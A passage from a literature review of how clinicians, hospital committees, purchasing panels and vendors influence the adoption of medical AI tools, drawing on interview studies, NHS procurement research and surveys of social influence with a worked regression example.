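The cardiologists in the American study doubted the calculator at first. One thought the patient registry behind it was too small and not detailed enough. Another called it a great start but said "I need to see revalidation multiple times". A validation study published in a respected cardiology journal in 2022 did not settle their concerns. According to Dexter and colleagues, many became more willing to use the calculator after attending conferences and hearing respected colleagues endorse it. After several months of use,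 most physicians said its predictions were accurate.

This is the most direct account of colleagues changing clinicians' minds in any of the six studies, but the passage about conferences is the researchers' own observation. They kept field notes throughout the project and used them for findings that did not come up in the formal interviews. They quote no physician who credits a colleague with changing his or her mind. Two of the three researchers also belonged to the group that developed the patient decision aid containing the calculator.

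*Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*, an earlier paper from the same project, reports a different result from interviews with 40 patients and physicians about a survival predictor for the same kind of pump. Their trust depended mainly on the accuracy and validity of the estimates, and less on endorsement from others. The two results may be compatible. A physician asked in advance what would convince her is likely to name evidence, because that is what a good physician is supposed to want. When the evidence arrives, she may not have time to scrutinise it and may accept the verdict of a colleague who has examined it.

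Dexter and colleagues say the physicians also came to trust the calculator more through using it themselves. But a few months of use cannot show whether a prediction of two-year survival was right, and if a patient receives the pump, nobody will learn how long she would have lived without it. The physicians who called the calculator accurate were probably reporting that its predictions matched their own judgement. One of them had already said that clinicians knew the factors behind its predictions well.

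Rank affected who used the calculator. One cardiologist, a division chief, explained the scores to trainees and surgeons, and Dexter and colleagues thought the chief's standing made others more likely to adopt the calculator. Physicians also began handing the task of presenting the score to nurse coordinators. One coordinator refused, explaining that "it would not be within our practice to share that number" with a patient. The refusal halted the calculator's introduction at that centre, despite a physician's enthusiasm for it.

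Khumalo and Alaqra's participants in Swedish cancer care said that colleagues talked informally about which tools were best at which tasks and how much time a new one had saved. Enthusiasts whom the researchers call AI champions helped spread news of the tools. But some staff hesitated to adopt tools that were not yet widely accepted, even when enough evidence supported them. Nobody told radiologists at one institution about a program early in the process, so they resisted it even though other institutions had accepted it.

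Khumalo and Alaqra classify the informal conversations as social influence in UTAUT's sense. The label fits loosely, because a conversation about which program outlines organs most accurately mostly conveys information. A hospital that wanted to encourage such conversations would need to give staff time to compare results, and pressure from managers would help little.

Three of the 22 eye-care professionals said that the medical community's reception of AI would influence their decision, through guidelines or the experience of other institutions. One ophthalmologist wanted to visit a reference clinic that already used the tool, because "then you also know that it delivers what it promises". This ophthalmologist had used an AI tool before and had overridden it several times because following it might have endangered patients. A visitor to a reference clinic could learn how often such overrides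 happen, which a published accuracy figure does not show.

### What they said about professional bodies, regulators and vendors

Clinicians who mentioned professional bodies in these interviews mostly wanted to hear from them. A participant in the cancer care study wanted clinical guidelines to cover AI, including when its use is feasible and what its drawbacks are. A doctor in Singapore expected professional bodies to help review the program. A German hospital doctor said that certification by "higher centers" or approval by the World Health Organization would increase his or her trust, especially if well-known organisations and senior scientists supported the system.

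None of the clinicians quoted in the six studies said they had started or stopped using a device on a specialty society's recommendation. The interviews are therefore evidence that clinicians want guidance, but not that they would follow it.

Clinicians mentioned regulators mainly when discussing whether they could use a device at all. The eye-care professionals regarded regulatory approval as a prerequisite for adoption, but also complained that regulation made AI harder to introduce, since a clinic might break data protection rules by uploading images to a company's servers. One German doctor, who admitted being unable to fully understand the program, wanted a trustworthy regulatory body, whether a government agency or something closer to an open-source process. The doctor wanted this body to do the checks that users cannot do, and did not mention wanting to please it.

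The cancer care participants were less confident in the rules. They told Khumalo and Alaqra that an institution must notify Sweden's Medical Products Agency before it evaluates an AI application prospectively, but not before it buys one and puts it into use. They saw this as a loophole through which poorly evaluated tools could reach patients. Another participant warned that unclear guidelines tempt people to ignore them or work around them. The contrast with Singapore suggests that trust in regulators depends on the country and on what clinicians have seen of the regulatory process, but a comparison between one clinic and 19 people can't show how much of the difference is due to the country.

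Vendors had more influence on whether clinicians could keep using a device than on whether they believed in it. The eye-care professionals wanted an emergency number to call when the software failed, because a busy practice cannot wait an hour for a repair. In cancer care, participants praised suppliers who were available almost around the clock, and one met regularly with a company's developers to discuss improvements. Another worried about the many new companies: "Will they be here in 5 or 10 years, 20 years?" That worry led some to prefer software their own institution had developed.

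Clinicians distrusted companies' profit motive. An assistant in the eye-care study believed that companies publish only the studies that serve their interests. A hospital doctor in Germany would first ask whether a corporation had developed the system to make as much money as possible or whether it served the common good. A bad experience at one institution in the cancer care study supported this caution. The institution had validated a commercial product before buying it, but the product still produced too many false positives in use.

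Sales representatives may influence clinicians in ways the interviews did not reveal. Doctors may be unaware of this influence or unwilling to admit it, and many of those interviewed did not deal with vendors directly. At larger eye-care facilities, for example, department heads, IT departments and administrators took part in the final decision to buy.

### "Subjective norm" in interview research

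No American interview study appears to have coded FDA clearance, vendors and professional organisations as subjective norms. There is little evidence on subjective norms even for colleagues. The systematic review *Nurses’ Experiences Using AI in Clinical Practice* found only two studies that discussed them, one of which was quantitative and had a low response rate. Nurses accepted AI more readily where peers and team leaders had positive attitudes to it. The reviewers had low confidence in this finding and called it preliminary.

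Researchers also categorise similar remarks differently. Schaffernak and colleagues treated regulatory approval and vendor support as matters concerning the AI tool, and guidelines as part of the wider health system. Khumalo and Alaqra grouped regulation, vendors and guidelines under "external systems". Kuang and colleagues put regulatory oversight under organisational culture, with the institution's endorsement. Comparing the studies by counting codes would therefore measure these choices as well as the clinicians' views.

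Researchers who coded FDA clearance as a subjective norm would also have to ask clinicians what they believe the FDA wants them to do, because a clinician who says she would not use a device without clearance has only stated a condition for using it.

### How the method can produce the finding

Questions in an interview guide can prompt the answers that researchers later report. Kuang and colleagues based their guide on three frameworks, including TAM3 and the Theoretical Domains Framework, a catalogue of influences on professional behaviour. The constructs they took from TAM3 included subjective norm, and from the Theoretical Domains Framework they took "social influences" such as group norms. A doctor who is asked about her colleagues will usually find something to say about them, so the appearance of peer influence as a theme is weak evidence that it matters. The content of the remarks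 is more informative, because no guide would have suggested the idea that wide use offers protection in court.

The practice is common. In the German sepsis project *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*, researchers based their questions to intensive care physicians on UTAUT2, a later version of UTAUT. Project partners at the hospitals chose the physicians.

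The Welsh study reported a finding on social influence because its analytical framework, UTAUT2, includes that category, although no interview question concerned colleagues. Masawi and colleagues asked their ten participants eight questions about their role, their perception of AI, its use in hospitals and their training. They wrote that social influence was "less explicitly addressed in the interviews but can be inferred". They inferred it from participants having learned about AI from the media or hearsay, and from one never having seen anyone work with AI in a hospital. They suggested that participants lacked encouragement from peers and institutions. That may be true, but a doctor who has never seen AI at work has had no occasion to be influenced by colleagues who use it.

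General questions about AI also get general answers. Most of the German doctors wanted AI to be mandatory in all practices and hospitals if patient data were secure, although they also stressed that doctors should adopt it at their own pace. Negash and colleagues quote one general practitioner as saying both that AI "must be voluntary" and that it "must be mandatory for everyone". The two remarks may have concerned different uses of AI, and a participant thinking of one particular program would have been less likely to make both.

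Selection is a more serious problem for the Singapore study, because Kuang and colleagues recruited only doctors who had used the program at least once. The doctor who spoke of the herd effect explained how colleagues' non-use might put someone off using the program. Anyone put off completely was ineligible, so the interviews cannot show how often this happens. If the effect is strong, the study would underestimate it.

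Other samples lean towards enthusiasts. The American cardiologists were "physician champions" who had agreed to regular interviews as part of that role. They had helped to design what the calculator showed to patients, and persuaded the researchers, for instance, to present the chance of survival instead of the chance of death. They also argued against a randomised trial, saying that the calculator was already standard care and that withholding it from some patients would be unethical. Physicians who had not worked on it might have been slower to call it standard. Schaffernak and colleagues recruited partly through professional societies, trade newsletters and a conference, where people interested in new technology are easy to find. Khumalo and Alaqra approached 135 people and recruited 19. The Welsh doctors all had links to one church community, which may have made them franker, but they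 cannot be assumed to be typical.

In the Singapore study, a family physician interviewed participants in consultation rooms at their own workplace. Several of the researchers worked there too. One had overseen the introduction of the program and sat in on the first two sessions, then stopped attending in case their presence discouraged criticism. None of the researchers supervised the participants, and junior doctors were never in a focus group with their supervisors. Even so, a doctor there would find it easier to praise the institution than to admit ignoring its program.

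The finding that doctors trusted the institution is the most vulnerable to this bias. Their complaints deserve more weight because they were harder to make. Doctors told a fellow physician that the program flagged too much, that the institution had not explained the program's purpose and that nobody questioned orders from above. Kuang and colleagues found the same themes in the individual interviews and the focus groups, so the presence of colleagues probably wasn't why doctors mentioned peer influence. The comparison cannot show whether the interviewer or the building affected the answers, because both were the same in the interviews and the focus groups.

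### Reasons, and the order in which they matter

Interviews cannot measure how strongly colleagues or institutions influence clinicians, but they can uncover clinicians' reasons. One doctor may follow her colleagues because she thinks they have judged the program correctly, and another because he does not want to be the only one who made that choice if a case goes to court. With better accuracy data from the clinic, the first doctor might not need to rely on colleagues. A written statement from the employer about who is liable would be more useful to the second.

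Interviews can also show when each reason matters. In Singapore, doctors were willing to try the program if they understood its purpose, thought existing practice needed to change and were open to new ways of working. Some saw no need for it because they considered a 90-minute wait for a report acceptable. Whether they kept using it depended more on how accurate and useful they found it. Almost a third of the eye-care professionals expected their trust to grow gradually, and many said they would first compare the AI's results with their own. The American study has the best evidence on the order in which reasons matter, because the researchers returned to the same centres over several years, whereas Kuang and colleagues interviewed each doctor once and relied on the doctors' memories of the earlier stage.

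This order agrees with the TAM3 results, in which other people's views lost influence over time. That influence should fade faster when clinicians find out sooner whether a device was right. The Singapore doctors received a radiologist's report within a day, so each could build her own record of the program's mistakes in a few weeks, while the American cardiologists would have had to wait years. A survey that measures social influence only once, three months after a device arrives, could therefore find little of it among the Singapore doctors and a good deal among the cardiologists, even if both groups had been equally open to influence at the start.

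Interviews can also serve as the pilot that Ajzen recommended before a survey. The Singapore interviews suggest that a questionnaire for primary care doctors should have separate questions about radiologists, the employer and fellow primary care doctors, because the standard UTAUT items don't distinguish between them.

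## Interviews with the people who buy, supply and oversee AI in hospitals

Before the doctors in Singapore first used their chest X-ray program, other people had chosen it, validated it and decided how many false alarms it should give. People who make these decisions are open to the same influences as clinicians. A purchasing panel may follow another hospital, defer to a professional body, believe a sales presentation or mistake a regulator's mark for proof of quality, and the hospital's clinicians then have to work with the product it chose.

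Much of the evidence about the people who buy, supply and oversee hospital AI comes from England, where the National Health Service (NHS) has paid for hospitals to try AI in chest imaging. The obstacles to adoption described in earlier interviews with a dozen NHS informants included IT infrastructure and unclear language about AI. Newer studies follow particular purchases and committees.

### Committees run by volunteers

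For *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025) interviewed 22 people in or around radiology, half in the United States and half in the UK. Sixteen were radiologists, radiation oncologists or medical physicists, and the others were researchers, company staff and a former regulator. Fifteen had helped oversee AI in their own hospital, through a professional society, or both.

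Practice varied widely across the participants' 15 institutions. Some hospitals put a tool through several rounds of approval, while others had no policy in force. The UK hospitals differed from each other as much as the American ones did, even though the NHS is more centralised. One US radiologist described departments that had adopted AI tools one at a time until somebody realised they had five and were not really tracking the quality of any. The radiologist contrasted this with CT scanners, which nobody would expect to operate without training. Some participants thought of AI as just more software, which may explain why it attracted less scrutiny.

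Hospital AI committees usually began with motivated staff, whom Ganesh and colleagues call "governance entrepreneurs". A few had the work in their job descriptions, but many did it unpaid, and some hospitals left parts of it to medical students and doctors in training. Many who pushed for formal oversight were scientists responsible for checking equipment. Some complained that managers overlooked them when buying AI and then expected their advice on quality. They volunteered partly because they thought it was right and partly, it seems, to gain a say in what the hospital bought.

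The committees also differed in power. One American participant said that their committee rarely rejected proposals and mostly sent them back for better documentation or justification. The participant said people would bypass the committee if it refused too often, and that committees elsewhere saw it as their job to turn down tools they did not expect to be useful.

A hospital's approval is therefore a much more reliable signal at some hospitals than at others. The Singapore doctors correctly assumed that their institution had added safeguards, but a clinician whose committee approves nearly everything could be wrong to assume the same, and she would have no easy way of finding out.

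*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026), a literature review, found general agreement that such a committee should include data scientists, clinicians, ethical and legal experts, and patient representatives. Real committees may be narrower. *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* (2025) surveyed 36 American research centres and found that 94% involved senior leaders in decisions about generative AI, while nurses took part far less often. Those decisions concerned a different kind of AI, but leaving nurses out could cause problems with medical devices too. A committee without nurses might not have foreseen the nurse coordinator's refusal that halted the heart pump calculator at one American centre.

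### Too many advisers

The people on these committees wanted help from professional bodies, but many felt they already had too many advisers. One US radiologist compared the organisations issuing guidance to a dog marking as much of the neighbourhood as it can. In England, a consultant radiologist listed the national device regulator, the Royal College of Radiologists, the British Institute of Radiology and two NHS bodies, and added that some guidance from three years earlier no longer applied. Clinicians who want to follow their profession's advice therefore have to work out which guidance to use.

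In 2024 five radiology societies, including the ACR, published a joint statement on buying and monitoring AI. Ganesh and colleagues came across it during their research but did not establish whether their participants knew of it. One American committee had modelled itself on recommendations in a medical journal, so published advice can reach hospitals. The surgical society SAGES now addresses hospitals as well as surgeons. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026), it recommends that hospitals appoint an officer to vet AI tools, monitor them and phase out those that perform badly.

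The influences of professional bodies and local committees partly overlap. Five of the 22 participants worked on both, and those who wrote guidance for societies described much the same volunteer effort as those who set up committees. When a hospital's policy agrees with a society's guidance, this may partly reflect the views of a small group of enthusiasts.

Participants wanted standard guidance but also wanted hospitals to check each device on their own patients. Ganesh and colleagues see a tension between the two, because a mandatory standard could prevent a hospital from allowing for its own population, while complete local freedom would favour hospitals with money and expertise. Both wishes can be met if a national body sets out how to test a device and each hospital runs the test, though a small hospital would still need staff to do this.

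### How NHS hospitals chose chest software

In 2023 NHS England began a £21 million programme to put AI for chest imaging into 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) studied 10 of the 12 regional networks that bought the software. It draws on 51 interviews, observations of 57 meetings and other activities, and 166 documents, so its findings do not depend only on what buyers remembered or chose to say.

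Before they could bid, suppliers had to show that they met the requirements of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, as well as rules on data protection and cybersecurity. Each network received between four and nine bids. Every bidder had met the MHRA's requirements, so the networks could not use them to choose between bids. A panel of clinicians, IT specialists and others scored the bids on criteria such as clinical effectiveness and cost.

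Panel members found it difficult to choose between bids. Some doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell them apart, and several complained that there was too much supporting documentation, some of it too technical. Bidders had rarely adapted their proposals to local computer systems. Ramsay and colleagues report that a demonstration on the hospital's own imaging system might have helped. Most of the winning products had scored highest on quality, but those scores were based largely on suppliers' written descriptions.

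Clinicians in some trusts preferred a supplier they already worked with. They had some reason to, because they knew how well its software fitted their systems and how quickly it answered the phone. But this preference also gives an advantage to whichever vendor arrived first, perhaps with a subsidised pilot. The networks tried to limit this advantage by having panel members score bids independently against fixed criteria.

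Sixteen suppliers bid across the ten networks, and only two won. Those two may have had the best products, but the networks also shared specifications and example questions, so their panels were probably looking for similar things. There may also have been a cascade, in which later panels gave weight to earlier choices, but Ramsay and colleagues don't report whether this happened. Even if it didn't, a hospital that treated the ten decisions as independent would overestimate the evidence for the winners.

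Buyers also decided who would see the software's output. Some networks showed it only to radiologists, and others to all clinical staff. That choice can change how much clinicians rely on each other. A UK radiologist told Ganesh and colleagues about a case in which AI reported bleeding in the brain but a radiologist found none. The treating physician had seen the AI result and insisted that the radiologist call a specialist at another centre in the middle of the night to confirm there was no bleeding.

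NHS England had expected trusts in the programme to start using the software in December 2023, but the first did so in May 2024. By June 2025, 43 of the 66 trusts were using it. Suppliers that had lost bids contributed to the delay because every network had to answer their queries, which sometimes included allegations of bias and legal challenges. Trusts also had separate approval procedures and often refused to accept each other's forms.

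### Local champions

A champion is a staff member who promotes a tool locally and helps colleagues use it. Six of the ten networks told Ramsay and colleagues that clinical champions were important, mainly because they could help get the software through local approval. Eight networks planned to train "super users", clinicians who would then train everyone else.

The vendor's staff led the super-user training that the researchers observed. A doctor may therefore learn about the software from a trusted colleague who learned about it from the vendor. In Ajzen's terms, she may be motivated to comply with the super user even if she has no wish to comply with the vendor. This need not mislead her, since the trainers stressed that clinicians must finish their own reading before looking at the AI result, and that the clinician's interpretation takes precedence. But the training did not address some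 senior clinicians' concern about who would be accountable if a condition went undetected.

Some vendors choose the champions themselves. *Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and colleagues, 2025) describes "vendor-appointed" champions drawn from hospital staff in Israel. Colleagues who do not know about the appointment might assume such a champion is impartial. A participant in *Enabling Physicians to Make an Informed Adoption Decision on Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Hennrich, Doctor and colleagues, 2025) warned that physicians who help to develop AI may have commercial interests in it.

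*Vendors' perspectives on AI implementation in medical imaging and oncology* (Stogiannos, Skelton and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 83 people at companies that make or sell imaging and cancer AI. Asked what successful deployment requires, 5 respondents called for a clinical champion, fewer than the 11 who wanted consistent funding or the 9 who wanted IT support. A quarter of the 83 were clinical practitioners by background, so the distinction between colleague and vendor is unclear on the company side too.

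None of these studies compared departments with and without a champion. Champions probably come forward more readily where colleagues are already interested, so heavy use in a department with a champion doesn't show that the champion caused it. Installing software without consulting anyone does seem to provoke resistance. A UK radiologist told Ganesh and colleagues that some practitioners had turned off a stroke detection tool that was introduced without enough consultation.

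### A vendor inside five radiology departments

*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly what a vendor does after a sale. The researchers visited five hospitals between September 2022 and January 2024 and conducted 34 interviews with staff, speaking to some both before and after the software arrived. They also interviewed seven people (eight according to the article's table) at the company that supplied it.

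The software looked for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays requested by family doctors. All five hospitals were in a randomised trial. On some days the software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, so that patients could have a same-day CT scan where appropriate. On other days staff could see its output but read the X-rays in the usual order.

The trial brought the software into the hospitals, each of which had a principal investigator, but the study names no local champion. The company's staff did much of the practical work. They helped settle the protocol, trained radiologists and radiographers, and assigned a "client partner" who worked closely with users during the first couple of weeks, which one employee called critical. Installation went fairly smoothly, and a systems designer at one hospital said it was no more troublesome than many IT projects.

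The obstacles lay in the hospitals' existing services and scanner capacity. One department had 13 radiographers qualified to report X-rays and already offered same-day CT scans, so its staff expected the software to make little difference. Another hospital had a shortage of CT slots, which vendor training could not fix. A radiologist there said that fitting in the patients the software brought forward meant delaying others.

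Radiographers also tended to go along with the software when it flagged an abnormality, even if they suspected a false alarm, because they remained responsible for anything they missed. Using logs of how often they agreed with the software to measure their trust in it would therefore overestimate that trust.

The software had a CE mark, so the company could legally sell it. But the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on whether treatments and technologies are worth paying for, had concluded that the evidence for this type of software did not justify routine use. NICE recommended that hospitals obtain the software through companies, research or non-core funding. One radiologist said NICE needed to judge whether AI was value for money.

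### Pilots that led nowhere

Without such a recommendation, a lawful product may not be adopted nationally after its pilot. In *Beyond the pilot phase*, Patil and Stavropoulou (2026) interviewed 18 people at 11 AI companies that had received public money to test their products in the NHS. One of the two funding schemes aimed to produce the evidence for national adoption. None of the companies in that scheme had a plan for national adoption after the pilot, and two had stopped operating in the UK.

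A product manager said that hospitals had wanted to take part in research and try the tool but could not buy it, partly because of procurement rules and the lack of a clear recommendation from a national body. The manager also said that decision-makers still wanted more evidence after the company had delivered everything it promised. A medical director at the same company said that the time needed to bring a hospital on board fell from several months to a few weeks when a national team became involved.

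These are the companies' own accounts, and a company whose pilot did not lead to sales has reason to blame the system. Vendors surveyed by Stogiannos and colleagues showed a similar tendency. When asked what stopped them from meeting customers' expectations, 55% mentioned a lack of engagement from clinical settings and only 16% mentioned algorithms that did not perform well enough. Even so, hospital staff confirm part of what the companies said. One of them was the radiologist who wanted NICE to judge AI, a potential user with no product to sell.

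### Clinicians as testers in Israel

*Use First, Trust Later?* (Raz, 2025) reports interviews with 65 managers and physicians, mostly radiologists, at four Israeli hospitals that used AI to analyse medical images. The suppliers had set the algorithms not to learn after installation, because a device that changes itself could need a new authorisation. The software therefore could not adapt to a hospital's patients, so staff changed how they used it.

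Staff thought the systems tended to give too many alerts, and managers told physicians to adjust the alert threshold to their needs. One physician filtered out brain haemorrhage alerts at night because the software was oversensitive, and wished the software could be taught "like a real team member". One manager made everyone in the department give feedback on the system. Many interviewees criticised the lack of clear rules for using AI after purchase, but it also left them free to experiment.

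Some physicians disliked becoming the product's quality testers. Others enjoyed it, and one said they were more engaged because they felt part of the development team. Clinicians who have helped to adjust a product are probably more willing to use it, but may also be less impartial when another hospital asks for their opinion.

Local adjustments can also mislead hospitals that rely on each other's experience. If a department raises the alert threshold, it will receive fewer false alarms but may miss more haemorrhages. Another hospital could hear that the product rarely gives false alarms, install it with the factory settings and get very different results. Advice from a reference hospital is therefore much more useful if it includes the settings.

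### What physicians need to know before deciding

Hennrich and colleagues asked what would help physicians make an informed decision about AI for medical imaging. They drew on 19 articles and interviews with 14 people in Europe and Australia. Nine of the 14 were AI researchers or developers. Their paper describes the other five as radiologists, although its table lists one as a physicist.

Participants said a physician should know how the developers trained and tested the product, where it fails and how it would improve care for the use in question. One radiologist wanted studies that large companies had not commissioned. Another said radiologists did not even know whether AI was financially worthwhile for them. Participants also wanted a product to warn the user when its prediction was uncertain. Several thought evidence of benefit could matter more than a full explanation of how the algorithm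 works, since doctors already accept a colleague's opinion without knowing exactly how the colleague reached it.

Potential users asked for similar facts in *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026), a European interview study. The study lists eight questions for vendors, on topics such as the tool's purpose, accuracy, training data, limitations and possible misuse. None is about whether a regulator has cleared the tool or which other hospitals use it.

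In interviews by Hennrich and colleagues, an AI expert said that role models must come from the same discipline, because physicians believe colleagues in their own field more than technology experts or consultants. A radiologist agreed and went further, asking for role models for each specialty and each use. If they are right, a hospital cannot expect an enthusiastic radiologist to persuade its cardiologists.

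### Clearance as a condition of entry

Buyers in most of these accounts required regulatory clearance and then applied further criteria, which depended on their resources and the rules they had to follow.

| Buyers or users | Part played by clearance | What else they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| NHS chest imaging networks (Ramsay and colleagues) | Required before a supplier could bid | Panels' scores of written bids; in some trusts, a preference for a known supplier |
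| Several US academic centres (Ganesh and colleagues) | Not enough for deployment | Committee review, with tests on local data in some hospitals |
| NHS pilot sites (Patil and Stavropoulou) | Not enough for purchase | Waited for funding and a national recommendation |
| Israeli hospitals (Raz) | Allowed use but left performance uncertain | Adjustments and feedback after installation |

Local testing was recommended but hard to arrange. The usual method is "shadow mode", in which the software analyses real scans in the background while staff compare its output with their own findings. Several participants told Ganesh and colleagues that manufacturers were reluctant to offer trial periods. A UK radiologist said that procurement rules provided no real mechanism for testing each product on the hospital's own data, so buyers had to ask for evidence and score that instead. Even a successful test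 shows only that the software worked at the time. A participant at a UK academic hospital said that getting a tool approved took so much work that later checks became an afterthought.

Other hospitals' experience could replace some of this testing, but buyers had little access to it. One US radiologist complained that AI had no equivalent of *Consumer Reports*, the American product-testing magazine, and wanted a neutral collection of real performance data. Hospitals were reluctant to publish such data because they worried about liability and their reputations. The English networks shared specifications and procurement questions, which helped them run a competition, but few had results to share yet.

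Not everyone understood clearance as a minimum standard. A UK clinical scientist recalled a sales call in which the vendor emphasised its CE mark. When the scientist told a radiologist that the mark did not mean the tool would work on the hospital's own data, the radiologist, who had already deployed AI tools, said they had thought it did. This is a single second-hand anecdote, but it shows how a vendor can draw on a regulator's authority without saying anything false.

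### The hospitals that said no

Hospitals that rejected AI, or could not manage it, are largely missing from this research. Two hospitals withdrew from the English lung cancer trial before installing the software. Stavropoulou and colleagues wanted to ask why, but their ethical approval covered only hospitals that went ahead. Of the two networks missing from the study of the chest imaging programme, one had joined late and the other was struggling badly with implementation. In Israel, hospital managers identified the interviewees. Ganesh and colleagues recruited partly at conferences and through professional contacts, which favours people with a strong interest in the subject.

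All but one of the American participants worked at academic medical centres, which have more money and expertise than most hospitals. The exception, a radiologist at a community hospital, said that the hospital lacked resources and so trusted vendors to report how well their products performed, although an independent evaluator would be better. This is only one radiologist's account, but if many community hospitals work this way, vendors have the most influence in community hospitals, which researchers have studied least.

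## Surveys of social influence and of whose approval clinicians want

Researchers have used surveys to estimate how commonly clinicians follow colleagues or distrust vendors, and how much this matters compared with the device's usefulness. In most of these surveys, clinicians rate their agreement with statements about AI, and the researchers calculate which ratings are associated with an intention to use it. In a few, clinicians say directly whose approval they want.

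### The pooled result

*Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a meta-analysis by Dingel and colleagues, combines the results of 17 studies of AI software that gives recommendations on diagnosis, treatment or prognosis. The studies covered 3,871 health practitioners and medical students. Eleven of the studies came from Asia and only one from the United States.

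Clinicians who reported more social influence tended to report a stronger intention to use the software, with a pooled correlation of 0.66. Performance expectancy, the belief that the software will improve one's work, had the same correlation with intention. Trust in the software had a slightly higher correlation (0.73), and perceived risk had a much weaker, negative one (−0.21).

These figures are corrected for measurement error. The uncorrected correlation for social influence was 0.57. People answer questionnaires a little inconsistently, and this random error makes two opinions look less closely related than they are. The standard correction is to divide the correlation by an estimate of the scales' reliability. If both scales had a reliability of 0.86, for example, the corrected correlation would be 0.57 ÷ 0.86 = 0.66. The 0.66 therefore estimates what perfectly reliable questionnaires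 would have found.

The relationship is also fairly consistent. Dingel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between 0.52 and 0.80 in 80% of settings. Two of UTAUT's main predictions are that social influence matters more where use is mandatory and less as users gain experience. Dingel and colleagues could not test these because too few studies had recorded whether use was mandatory or how experienced the users were.

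### Surveys with different results

Four surveys published in 2026 had less consistent results. *Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence* (Alrashed and Alsaheil) surveyed 521 health professionals in Saudi Arabia. *Medical Practitioners’ Acceptance and Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Zhu and colleagues) surveyed 166 hospital staff and medical students in Lanzhou, the capital of China's poorest province. *Barriers, Facilitators, and Intention to Use AI for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Kritz, Holawatsch and colleagues) surveyed 46 Austrian doctors, 41 of whom answered enough questions for the main analysis. *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice Among Chinese Physicians* (Shi, Tian and colleagues) surveyed 4,024 physicians across China.

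All four used regression or a related method to estimate how social influence relates to intention when other ratings, such as performance expectancy, stay the same. The estimates are on different scales, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Survey | Social influence and intention, before adjustment | After adjustment for other ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Dingel and colleagues, 15 samples | Correlation of 0.66 | 0.27 with the other UTAUT variables; 0.07 to 0.19 with trust added |
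| Alrashed and Alsaheil, 521 people | – | 0.01 overall; −0.30 among nurses |
| Zhu and colleagues, 166 people | Average rating of 4.07 among those willing to use AI and 3.78 among the rest | Odds ratio of 3.17 |
| Kritz and colleagues, 41 doctors | – | 0.39 |
| Shi and colleagues, 4,024 physicians | Correlation of 0.33 | 0.02 as published |

Most surprisingly, Saudi nurses who rated social influence one point higher on the five-point scale rated their intention to use AI 0.3 points lower on average, when their other ratings were the same. Alrashed and Alsaheil suggest that nurses see pressure from peers or supervisors as an order imposed on them. That may be right, but the survey included only 75 nurses, and the analysis adjusted for about ten variables at once. Among the 160 physicians, a one-point higher rating of social influence went with an intention 0.10 points higher, a difference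 small enough to be due to chance.

*Acceptance of artificial intelligence clinical assistant decision support system* (2025), a Chinese study of AI software for preventing blood clots, found that social influence had no significant effect on nurses' intentions to use the software. One explanation it offers is that departments and managers gave staff too little guidance on the software, so nurses had little influence to respond to. This is nearly the opposite of the Saudi explanation that nurses felt too much pressure.

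Research on nurses who have used AI does not yet show how much subjective norms affect them. *Nurses' Experiences Using AI in Clinical Practice* found two studies that discussed such norms, 17 that discussed usefulness and 16 that discussed training, equipment and similar conditions. One of the two studies of norms was an uncontrolled French trial of an eHealth system for older people living at home. The review excluded studies of nurses who had only imagined using AI, and its last search was in September 2023. The low count for norms shows that researchers had seldom reported on them among actual users, but it is not evidence that norms have little effect on nurses.

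### A province where few doctors had seen the software

In Lanzhou, social influence was the only one of seven factors with a significant relationship to willingness to use AI. Each extra point on the social influence scale multiplied the odds that a respondent was willing by about three (odds ratio 3.17), if the other ratings stayed the same. But the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 8.8. Only 33 respondents were unwilling, which is too few to separate the effects of seven related opinions. When Zhu and colleagues examined social influence alone, the difference between willing and unwilling respondents narrowly missed statistical significance.

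The paper also reports its survey inconsistently. The abstract describes one hospital, but the methods section lists four. One of the predictors in the regression table is a variable that the text identifies as the outcome.

The 16 interviews in Lanzhou are more informative. Most of the doctors had learned about AI decision support from the internet, because their hospital had barely introduced it. They said that if the software became available and their colleagues adopted it, they would quickly adopt it too, so that colleagues and patients would see them as up to date. In TAM2 this would be identification, or use for the sake of standing. The result also fits the TAM3 finding that other people's views matter most before users can judge a system for themselves. But the doctors' colleagues had not used the software either, so the doctors were guessing how they would react if colleagues adopted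 it.

An older survey in China, *Radiation Oncologists’ Perceptions of Adopting an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Technology* (2021), also found a strong effect. It asked about software that outlines organs and tumours before radiotherapy. Intention to use the software was much more strongly related to social influence than to performance expectancy, which the study attributes to a culture that values hierarchy and personal connections. But Dingel and colleagues found that the strength of the relationship between social influence and intention did not vary with how individualist a country's culture was. A simpler possible explanation is that the questionnaire's statements about social influence covered department heads, superiors and hospital leaders, some of whom can give a doctor orders in any country, as well as friends and colleagues.

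### How a strong correlation becomes a weak or negative coefficient

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in calculation. A correlation shows whether clinicians who feel more social influence have stronger intentions to use the software. A regression coefficient shows whether this is still true among clinicians who think equally well of the software.

With two predictors, the standardised coefficient of the first is:

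β₁ = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the predictors' correlations with intention, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. The coefficient is the difference in intention, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in the first predictor when the second stays the same.

Suppose social influence and performance expectancy each correlate 0.66 with intention, as in the meta-analysis, and 0.7 with each other. The coefficient for each is then:

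(0.66 − 0.66 × 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7²) = 0.198 ÷ 0.51 = 0.39

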